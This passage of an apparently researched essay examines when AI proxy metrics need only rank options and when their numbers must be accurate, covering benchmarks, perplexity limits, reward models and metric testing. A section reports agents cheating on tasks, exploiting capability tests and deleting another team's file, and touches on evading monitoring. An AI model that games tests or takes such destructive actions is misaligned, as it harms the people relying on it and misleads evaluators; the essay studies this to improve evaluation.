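The shared error cancels out when two datasets are compared, as a test's easiness does when two models are compared on it. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 3 points for the shared error and 1 point for each dataset's own error. A single forecast then has an error with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, but if one dataset is truly 2 points better than another, the forecasts rank them correctly 92% of the time. If the whole 3.2 points were each dataset's own error, the ranking would be correct only 67% of the time. A developer who knows only the average forecast error can't tell which case applies.

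Accurate forecasts can also rank options little better than chance. If the forecasts have no shared error and each misses by only about 1 point, but the true gap between the options is 0.1 points, the order is right 53% of the time. A wrong choice then loses only 0.1 points.

Small models trained with the same settings can still have different errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on each of two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, changed which version won. Developers usually tune the large run's learning rate to their chosen dataset, so a fixed rate in the small runs can favour a dataset that would lose after tuning.

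Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate far below normal. For one training step with learning rate η, the change in loss is roughly

−η × (alignment of the training data with the test data) + η² × (a curvature term)

When the learning rate η is tiny, the second term is close to zero and the ranking depends on alignment. Across 23 datasets, cutting the learning rate to a thirtieth of a common value raised the Spearman correlation between the proxy's ranking and that of tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. A proxy trained this slowly learns much less, so its loss is a worse estimate of the large model's loss, but it ranks the datasets better. This result covers only loss on one collection of text, and the ranking on benchmark accuracy may not improve as much.

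Developers can also forecast the gap between two options' scores directly. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested proposed changes to recommendation models by comparing each with an unchanged baseline at reduced scale. The gaps changed smoothly with scale even when the separate scores were noisy. For the simpler of the two main models, fewer than 10% of the changes switched between helping and hurting at full scale, and most of those had effects too small to distinguish from run-to-run noise.

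Better forecasts of the gaps did not improve the ranking much. On the larger model, fitting a curve to the training history cut the average error for one prediction target by 67%, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.71, which is a small difference with just seven changes to rank.

### Signal and noise

If order depends on gaps and a single forecast does not, different properties of a benchmark should matter for each. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this on 30 benchmarks, partly with the DataDecide models. They define

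signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints / average score

A model's score moves up and down between checkpoints, the copies saved during training, even when the model has nearly stopped improving. Heineman and colleagues found that this movement correlates closely with the variation between separate training runs, which takes far more compute to measure.

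Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well across benchmarks, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it. Heineman and colleagues also used scaling laws to forecast the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. The forecast error had a correlation of 0.65 with the large model's noise. The spread between models does not affect this error, because the forecast is for only one model. A benchmark on which all datasets give similar scores can therefore be easy to forecast but useless for choosing between them.

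Reducing noise improved predictions of both the winner and the score. When Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's score over its final checkpoints, decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3% for 60-million-parameter models. Averaging the smaller models' checkpoints reduced the error in forecasting the same average from 1.03% to 0.86%, and also reduced forecast error on 20 of the 30 individual benchmarks.

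The researchers also ranked the subjects within MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio. Using only the top 16 of the 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A subset of six topics from AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, raised it by 5 points. These subsets had fewer questions than the full benchmarks, so adding questions does not always make a benchmark better for choosing between options. The gains might be smaller on new datasets, since the researchers could see the results for every subset size.

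Changing the score had a larger effect. Small models often cannot solve a task, so their accuracy stays near chance whatever they trained on. Bits per byte measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table compares it with each benchmark's usual score. Forecast error is for the 13-billion-parameter model, and decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the order of 1-billion-parameter models.

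| Benchmark | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 11.9% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| ARC Easy | 5.3% | 0.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| SocialIQA | 0.4% | 1.9% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Jeopardy | 3.5% | 18.6% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| SQuAD | 7.6% | 27.8% | 59.7% | 61.7% |

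On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the forecast of the usual score was almost exact, but that score was barely better than a coin toss for choosing a dataset. Using bits per byte instead made the forecast worse and the choice much more reliable. On Jeopardy, bits per byte made the forecast error five times as large without making the choice worse. The two columns come from different models and sizes, so they don't show both tests on the same prediction, but they do show that a low forecast error on a benchmark is poor evidence that the benchmark can rank datasets.

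Part of the improvement comes from predicting something easier. Heineman and colleagues score the small and large models the same way, so their bits-per-byte figures show how well small models predict which dataset will lead a 1-billion-parameter model to assign more probability to the correct answers. A developer may care more about which dataset leads the model to answer the most questions correctly. Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly and found that using the small models' probabilities raised decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. On two maths benchmarks, the probabilities helped only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability.

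### Better measures for small models

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each next word. A model too small to solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution. They combine ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the words to get 80 measures.

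On the DataDecide models, the best measure was how often the model's five most likely guesses included the next word or word fragment, with common words and fragments counting more. It reached a decision accuracy above 85% with models of about 4 million parameters. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do as well.

| Small model | Computation compared with the 1-billion-parameter model | Score used | Decision accuracy |
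|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | 0.001% | Patel and colleagues' best measure, ten benchmarks | above 85% |
| 60 million | 0.3% | Bits per byte, 30 benchmarks | 69% |
| 150 million | 2% | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | about 80% |
| 150 million | 2% | Usual scores, 30 benchmarks | 77% |
| 150 million | 2% | Bits per byte, 30 benchmarks | 84% |

The choice of score can matter more than the size of the model. On single benchmarks, size made little difference when Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte. Decision accuracy on MMLU was 91.5% with 60 million parameters and 92.0% with 150 million. The result in the first row is probably optimistic, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures after seeing the results, and a different measure was best when they ranked unrelated models on reasoning tasks.

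Patel and colleagues also forecast scores. They fitted curves to the early part of one 7-billion-parameter model's training and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as many steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with their measures, 5.9 with loss on general text and 5.5 with computation alone. Their measures gave the most accurate forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one their forecast was off by 6.9 points while the computation curve was almost exact. Because all ten forecasts are for the same training run, we can't tell much from them about how the error would vary across models.

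### Filling in missing benchmark scores

BenchPress, a method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, propose, predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible combinations. After rescaling the scores, BenchPress predicts each missing one as

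overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ are two numbers fitted to the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two fitted to the benchmark. The offsets cover how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of task than at others.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a model's published scores from its scores on five chosen benchmarks, the median error was 3.93 points. This slightly understates the error, because they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error and chose the five benchmarks using the same data. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier and five randomly chosen scores from each new model, and the median error was 4.83 points.

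In a separate setting, they hid half of every model's scores and checked how often BenchPress put two models in the right order on the same benchmark. It did so for 83.8% of all pairs, 88.0% of pairs whose true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. The median error in this setting was 4.6 points. These results are not directly comparable with the 3.93-point error, which comes from the five-benchmark setting. That setting hides scores from only one model at a time, so BenchPress has more information about the others.

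BenchPress had a typical error of 4.6 points, but it still ordered more than nine in ten pairs correctly when the true gap was at least five points. About 23% of the pairs had a smaller gap, and BenchPress ordered only about 56% of those correctly. The 56% is a rough estimate because it treats the published percentages as if they applied to all pairs together, when they are medians over benchmarks. Many of the pairs also compare one model's predicted score with another's true score, and in those pairs an error shared by all the predictions for a benchmark doesn't cancel.

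### When options cross

Single-size ranking assumes that the dataset that wins with small models will also win with large ones. We can compare the dataset from the scaling-law example, called A here, with a dataset B whose loss is 0.6/C^0.2 + 0.7. The same curve converts loss to accuracy for both.

| Computation | Loss, A | Loss, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 28.6% | 30.7% |
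| 10 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 38.4% | 39.9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 62.4% | 57.8% |

Dataset B does better than dataset A in small runs, but A overtakes it at 32 units of computation. A developer who ranks the datasets at 1 or 10 units chooses B and ends up 4.6 points worse than with A at 1,000 units. Repeating the small runs would reduce noise but make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

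A scaling law can in principle predict the crossing, because A's loss curve falls towards 0.6 and B's only towards 0.7. But small errors grow when the developer extends the curve. Suppose the developer fits A's curve to three runs, at 1, 3.2 and 10 units, and the last measured loss is 0.01 too high. The forecast loss at 1,000 units rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the forecast accuracy falls from 62% to 55%. That is below B's 58%, so the developer again chooses B. This may be why the scaling laws in DataDecide did no better than ranking, even though only they could have predicted a crossing.

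Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The fitted trends crossed often, but the 80% decision accuracy implies that relatively few crossings reversed the final order. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a real crossing. A model with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes through a small dataset than after 24, while one with 80 million did clearly better after 24. The paper points out that the order reverses whenever moving to the larger model reduces an option's lead by more than the size of that lead in the smaller model, and that measuring the smaller model more precisely does not reveal this change.

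There is less evidence from models above 1 billion parameters. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine datasets. The order of the conventional web datasets was broadly stable, and the gaps between them widened with model size, which makes the order easier to see. The exception was MixtureVitae, a dataset with a large share of maths, code and instructions, which rose from near the bottom at the smallest size to the middle group at the largest. That rise probably reversed the order of about a tenth of the 36 pairs of datasets.

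Whether MixtureVitae caught up also depends on the benchmarks. At 1.7 billion parameters, its average over 11 tasks was close to FineWeb-Edu's, a collection of educational web pages, but nearly all of the catching up came from two tasks where familiarity with instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64% to 59%.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers larger models, though the increase in size is smaller and the data are for fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. The researchers ranked seven selections of fine-tuning data on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model. Based on the published ranks, three or four of the 21 pairs changed order, which gives a decision accuracy of 81% to 86%. The selection that came first on the small model came second on the large one, 0.02 points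 behind the winner. But the third-place selection fell to fifth, behind two that it had beaten by 2.8 and 4.3 points on the small model.

These reversal rates are similar to DataDecide's, but they come from only nine datasets and seven selections, and from models far smaller than the largest that developers now train.

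## When do the numbers themselves have to be right?

The numbers have to be right when someone compares a score with a fixed limit, weighs a gain against the resources it requires, or adds up scores for different qualities. In each case, a proxy that ranks perfectly can still lead to the wrong decision.

### Is the best one good enough?

A ranking of AI systems can show which one is least dangerous, but not whether that system is safe enough to use. Rankings have the same limit in science. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how young people's lives turn out. All the models predicted badly, which led researchers to ask whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. A ranking alone could not have prompted that question, because it would have looked the same if the best model had been almost perfect. The scores can't settle it by themselves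 either, since too little data or missing information about the families could also explain the poor predictions.

AI developers have committed to limits of this kind. Their safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie decisions about developing or releasing a model to test results, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies justify releases partly with upper bounds on risk. A benchmark can supply an upper bound only while models fail it. A model that can't do a task easier than the dangerous one probably can't do the dangerous one either, but a model that passes might.

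Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each agent's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes a case of cheating in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file another team was still using.

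At these rates, a company with 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about 8 cases of cheating a day from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every rate were a hundredth as large, the ranking would be the same, but the worst agent would cheat less often than the best one does now. Whether 8 cases a day are acceptable depends on how much harm they do and where they occur. An average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would face the 20% rate.

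Testing whether an agent's cheating rate is below a limit can take far more data than ranking agents. Ten runs of each agent would almost certainly be enough to rank GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly. A tester needs about 300 runs with no cheating to show with 95% confidence that an agent cheats less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it cheats less than 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that the runs are independent, so repeats of the same scenario count for less.

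More runs don't correct for cheating that the tester misses. The US standards agency NIST used a tool to search records of agent tests for cheating, and it warns that its figures reflect what the tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Suppose a tester catches two-thirds of each agent's cheating. Measured rates of 0.8% and 62.8% would then mean true rates of 1.2% and 94.2%. The measured rates still rank the agents correctly, but the better agent passes a 1% limit that it should fail.

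Undetected cheating also distorts capability limits. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and explains that a model can appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. These errors add to scaffold effects, which Hardy and colleagues found make agent benchmarks' scores less reliable than their rankings.

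### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which number a limit on AI development should use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

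Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gives to the N tokens (words or word fragments) of a test text, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower is better, so the limit would be a minimum. OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A developer whose latest model was 0.05 above a limit would reach it in more than two years at the old rate and in about four months at the new one. A ranking of the 13 models could not show this change of pace, because it doesn't record how far apart their scores are.

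A common limit also requires scores to be on the same scale. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 1,000. If one splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67. Only the second model would cross a limit of 0.70.

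Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, and Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI employees quickly said the figures are not hard to adjust. But the companies also use different test texts, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not the heights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is acceptable at first, because what matters most is how perplexity changes from model to model within one family. Those changes are enough to follow one company's progress, but not to decide whether two companies have reached the same limit.

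Anthropic's main objection applies to how perplexity ranks models as well as to the scale of its scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149.

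GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Measuring loss more precisely could not fix this, because loss ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Limits also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable, whereas a leaderboard gives them a reason to make their models look more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and a developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of e^(−100). This raises the model's log-perplexity by about 0.1, for example from 0.65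 to 0.75, but leaves the model hardly less useful.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. They note that Pachocki lists, as one of the difficulties, that perplexity is far removed from tests developers can act on. Even a perfectly measured log-perplexity of 0.70 does not show what a model can do, so developers can't tell from perplexity alone where the limit should be. Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

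### Gains and costs

Whether an improvement is worth its cost depends on how large it is. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, 6.9 percentage points less than Gemini 4 Neon. If a run with cheating costs a company $10 on average, choosing Sol saves it 69 cents a task. If the company's own tasks offer half as many opportunities to cheat, the saving is about 35 cents. Paying an extra 50 cents a task for Sol would be worthwhile in the first situation but not in the second, although Sol cheats less than Neon in both.

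The rates themselves don't need to be right for this decision. If the test overstated both by 3 points, the gap would still be 6.9 points and the company would make the same choice.

The same problem arises in best-of-n when a developer decides how many answers to draw. With the noisy proxy that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, best-of-16 produces only half the gain that the scores predict. If the extra answers cost three-quarters of what the predicted gain would be worth, a developer who trusts the scores will draw them and spend more than the actual gain is worth.

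### Adding several rewards

Developers often want answers to be good in more than one way, so they add up several rewards. Suppose two qualities matter equally, and a proxy ranks answers A and B correctly on both:

| | First quality | Second quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, true reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Answer B, true reward | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Answer A, proxy reward | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
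| Answer B, proxy reward | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

B is truly better by 0.2, but the proxy puts A ahead by 0.5 because it stretches A's lead on the first quality from 0.3 to 1 and leaves B's lead on the second at 0.5. Multiplying the first proxy reward by 0.3 would restore the true gap. Any positive multiplier below 0.5 would put B ahead, so a rough estimate of the scale is enough here. If A and B were closer in true value, the estimate would need to be more accurate.

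A common remedy is to standardise each reward before adding. The developer subtracts the reward's average over a sample of answers and divides by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger. This treats a typical difference in one quality as being as important as a typical difference in another, which may be wrong. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first quality and 0.4 on the second. Standardising turns A's lead of 0.3 into 3 and B's lead of 0.5 into 1.25. A now wins, even though the developer started with the true rewards.

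Developers using GRPO can standardise each reward separately within a group of answers, instead of standardising only the total. If the group contains just A and B, each answer gets 1 for the quality on which it scores higher and −1 for the other. Both totals are 0, so training favours neither answer. If developers standardised only the total, training would favour B with the true rewards but A with the proxy's.

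Another method compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. For each quality, the developer subtracts the reference's score from the answer's score and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference into the probability that annotators would prefer the answer. If the judgements are independent, adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks answers by their chance of beating the reference on every quality. With two qualities, an answer 3 points ahead on one and 1 point behind on the other has a 26% chance, while an answer 1 point ahead on both has a 53% chance, even though a plain sum would rate them equally. This method suits a developer who wants to avoid serious weaknesses, but it doesn't find the answer with the highest total quality.

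The table shows how much freedom a proxy has in each kind of decision.

| Decision | Changes to the proxy's scores that never affect it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best candidate | Any increasing transformation |
| Choosing the policy with the best average reward | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Weighing a gain against a known cost | Adding a constant |
| Choosing by the sum of several rewards | Adding a constant to each reward, and multiplying them all by the same positive number |
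| Comparing with a limit | Any change that keeps every score on the same side of the limit |

### Why preference data cannot supply these numbers

A reward model trained only on preferences can't show whether an answer clears a fixed threshold without additional information, because its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have true rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. If annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time in both cases, scores of 1 and 0 fit the data perfectly for both questions, but so do scores of 1 and 0 for the easy question and 101 and 100 for the hard one. A developer who wants to send poor answers to a human expert therefore can't use these scores to set one cut-off that works for both questions.

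A reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its zero points won't be completely random. But comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't connect those zero points with quality. Developers need other data for that, such as ratings of single answers, comparisons between answers to different prompts, or a reference answer of known quality for each prompt.

The unit of the scores is also a problem, because score gaps under the Bradley-Terry formula reflect how consistently annotators prefer an answer, not how much better it is. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while only 70% notice and reject an answer with a subtle but serious error. The formula gives score gaps of 2.9 and 0.8. A developer who added the scores would treat the spelling mistake as more than three times as important as the serious error.

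### Calibrated probabilities and accurate scores

The reward model in the spelling example is perfectly calibrated, because its probabilities match the annotators' choices, but its scores are a poor measure of how serious the mistakes are. Calibration and accuracy therefore have to be checked separately.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. If 100 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a safety classifier that gives every answer a 10% probability of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone find the unsafe ones.

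A classifier might rank all the answers correctly but give an 80% and a 90% probability of being unsafe to two answers whose true risks are 1% and 2%. If blocking a safe answer costs $1 and letting an unsafe one through costs $9, blocking pays only when the risk is above 10%. A developer who relied on the classifier's probabilities would block both answers, although neither should be blocked. If people have checked the safety of enough answers, the developer can use those answers to correct the probabilities with an increasing transformation, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

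For a trade-off like this, calibrated probabilities are enough to choose the action with the lowest average loss, given what the classifier can distinguish. They give the chance of harm, but the developer still has to determine the two losses from other sources.

### Ranking against a reference case

Defenders of ranking can reasonably reply that a proxy doesn't need an accurate scale to tell whether a system is over a limit, because it only has to put each system on the correct side. If a reference case has a true score exactly at the limit, ranking each system against that case is enough.

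The Frontier Model Forum describes a test that can work in this way. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and compare their success rates. The novices without the model are the reference case. If the limit is that the model must not help at all, testers only need to know which success rate is higher. If the limit allows some help, they have to measure how much the model adds, so the numbers themselves have to be accurate.

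Someone must also measure the reference's true score separately, because a ranking can't provide it. The reference should be close to the limit. If the limit is 50 and the references have true scores of 30 and 70, a system that ranks between them could be above or below the limit. With measured references at every multiple of 10, the ranking would work as a scale that locates a system to within 10 points.

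Testers should run the system and the reference under the same conditions, so that shared errors cancel. Even then, a proxy that favours one kind of system can give the wrong answer. If pretraining loss were the proxy and GPT-4.5 set the limit on acceptable capability, o3 would pass because its loss was higher, even though it scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 on capability. Ranking also fails if the system and the reference both get full marks on the test.

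If a company compares each new model only with its latest release, small increases in risk can add up undetected. Suppose its test can't detect an increase of less than 2 points. Ten successive models could each add almost 2 points and pass, and the last would be nearly 20 points riskier than the original reference. Comparing every model with the original would expose the increase.

A reference is hardest to find for dangers that no existing system poses. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be and accepts that developers may not be testing for them yet.

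## How should a proxy be tested before it is relied on?

People should test a proxy on the kind of decision they will use it for, with candidates as close in quality as the ones they will choose between. Four choices in the test's design can make a proxy look better or worse than it is: which candidates to compare, how to count ties, how much weight to give the top of the ranking, and whether to rank single answers or whole systems. Machine translation researchers have long dealt with these choices because they routinely check automatic quality scores, which they call metrics, against human ratings.

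### Which candidates to compare

Almost any proxy looks good on candidates that differ widely. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, independent for each candidate. The noise in the difference between two candidates then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points, and

chance of the right order = Φ(true gap / 2.8)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The proxy orders a pair 10 points apart correctly more than 99.9% of the time, and a pair 1 point apart only about 64% of the time. The table shows what a tester would find on average with five evenly spaced candidates.

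| Gap between neighbours | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | over 99.9% | over 0.99 | 1.6 |
| 1 point | 75% | 0.49 | 1.6 |

The proxy is equally noisy in both rows, and its absolute error is the same in both. That is an advantage over measures of order, but absolute error alone doesn't show whether an error of 1.6 points is small enough for the choice being made.

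Tests often use candidates that differ widely in quality. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating from logged data how well a policy would do. For several tasks, the candidates are 11 snapshots from one training run, ranging from random to expert behaviour. Someone choosing between two finished policies faces much smaller gaps in quality. Even with the wide range of candidates, the paper reports a rank correlation of only 0.25 on that part of the benchmark, compared with 0.69 on a part where the logged data more closely resembled the policies' behaviour.

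Testers can keep a wide range of candidates if they report accuracy separately for small and large gaps between them. If the proxy will be used to train a policy, the answers in the test should also come from that policy.

### How to count ties

A proxy that gives most answers the same score can look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on how the tester counts ties. Suppose it orders 10 of 100 pairs correctly and ties the other 90. Its accuracy is 100% if the tester drops the ties, 10% if they count as wrong, and 55% if each counts as half right. Counting a tie as half right makes sense if the developer would break ties at random, because a random choice picks the better answer half the time.

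Yang and colleagues, who built the reward model that scores all the answers together, also tested models that judge two answers at a time. They ranked four answers by how many comparisons each one won, which can produce ties. For one of these models, R1-Reward, they report a tau of 0.496 and a pairwise accuracy of 68%. Without ties, that tau would imply an accuracy of 75%. For reward models that give each answer a number, the reported accuracy is within a percentage point of what tau implies. Ties probably explain R1-Reward's larger gap, because they may count as wrong in pairwise accuracy but not in this version of tau.

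A test's result can also depend on how it treats missing scores. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studies how an online platform should choose a fast metric to stand in for profit when it tests changes on its customers. The platform has 69 candidate metrics, 262 past experiments, and several methods of estimating how closely each metric tracks profit. Provenzano counts ties and missing scores as wrong. In a simulation, one method correctly ordered 68% of the pairs of metrics it could score, but only 43% of all pairs, because it often returned no usable score. The 43% is more relevant to a company that has to rank every metric.

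The true scores can tie too. People comparing two translations often find no errors in either. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give a metric credit for predicting such ties:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs tied in both rankings) / all pairs

Many metrics score to several decimal places and almost never produce an exact tie, so this formula would put them at a disadvantage. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating small score differences as ties. Suppose people rate 40 of 100 pairs as equal, and a metric orders 45 of the other 60 correctly but never produces a tie. Its accuracy is 45%. Treating differences below half a point as ties might match 25 of the 40 true ties but lose 5 of the correctly ordered pairs, which would raise accuracy to 65%. The tester tries all thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

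Giving a proxy credit for correctly predicting ties is useful when someone wants to know whether two translations differ in quality. It matters less for best-of-n, where picking either of two equally good answers loses nothing, so a tester can leave out pairs with equal true scores.

### Noise in the true scores

Human judgements can contradict each other. Yang and colleagues collected about 94,000 comparisons of answers to questions about videos. Some formed cycles, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To get a consistent ranking, the researchers removed about 22% of the preferences in the combined data. A reward model can therefore lose points for agreeing with a preference that some people expressed.

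When two systems are nearly equal, their order in the human ratings may be luck. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy*, replace the right-or-wrong verdict on each pair with partial credit:

credit = 1 − |h − m|

Here h and m are p-values from two tests of whether one system is better than the other, with h based on human ratings and m on the metric's scores. A value near 0.5 means there is no evidence for either system over the other, and values near 0 and 1 are strong evidence for one or the other.

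| p-value from human ratings | p-value from the metric | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.54 |

The difference between 0.48 and 0.52 determines whether a metric is marked right or wrong under ordinary pairwise accuracy, but it hardly changes the result under soft pairwise accuracy. However, soft pairwise accuracy tests more than order, so a metric that ranks every pair of systems correctly can still lose credit if its scores imply much more or less certainty than the human ratings justify.

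Noise can also make a proxy look too good if the same chance variation affects both the proxy and the true score. Provenzano's platform measures a metric and profit on the same customers. If the customers who received a change happened to be big spenders, both numbers go up, and the metric appears to have predicted profit. To check how large this bias could be, Provenzano worked out what would happen if no change had any real effect. Choosing changes by a metric and measuring profit on the same customers still produced an apparent gain, with a median of 0.83 standard errors across the 69 metrics. When the two measurements used different customers, the gain was practically zero.

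### How much weight to give the top

Proxies B and C from the five-candidate example have the same tau, although B swaps the best two candidates and C swaps the worst two. Several other measures can distinguish them.

| Measure | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top-weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| NDCG, counting points above 50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NDCG, counting all points | 0.98 | 1.00 |
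| Regret | 10 | 0 |

This version of top-weighted tau gives each pair a weight of 1/i + 1/j, where i and j are the two candidates' true ranks. The top two candidates form a pair with a weight of 1.5, and the bottom two form a pair with a weight of 0.45. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure for search engines, takes the true scores in the proxy's order, divides the score in place k by log₂(k + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the highest possible total.

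The two NDCG rows differ because adding a constant to every true score changes NDCG, even though the order and the regret stay the same. NDCG therefore requires true scores with a meaningful zero, which preference data can't provide.

The simplest top-weighted measure is best-of-n accuracy, the share of questions on which the proxy gives its highest score to the best answer. In the video test by Yang and colleagues, two pairs of models switch order when ranked by this measure instead of pairwise accuracy.

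| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 74.4% | 46.7% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 74.0% | 48.7% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 69.0% | 40.2% |
| R1-Reward | 68.4% | 44.8% |

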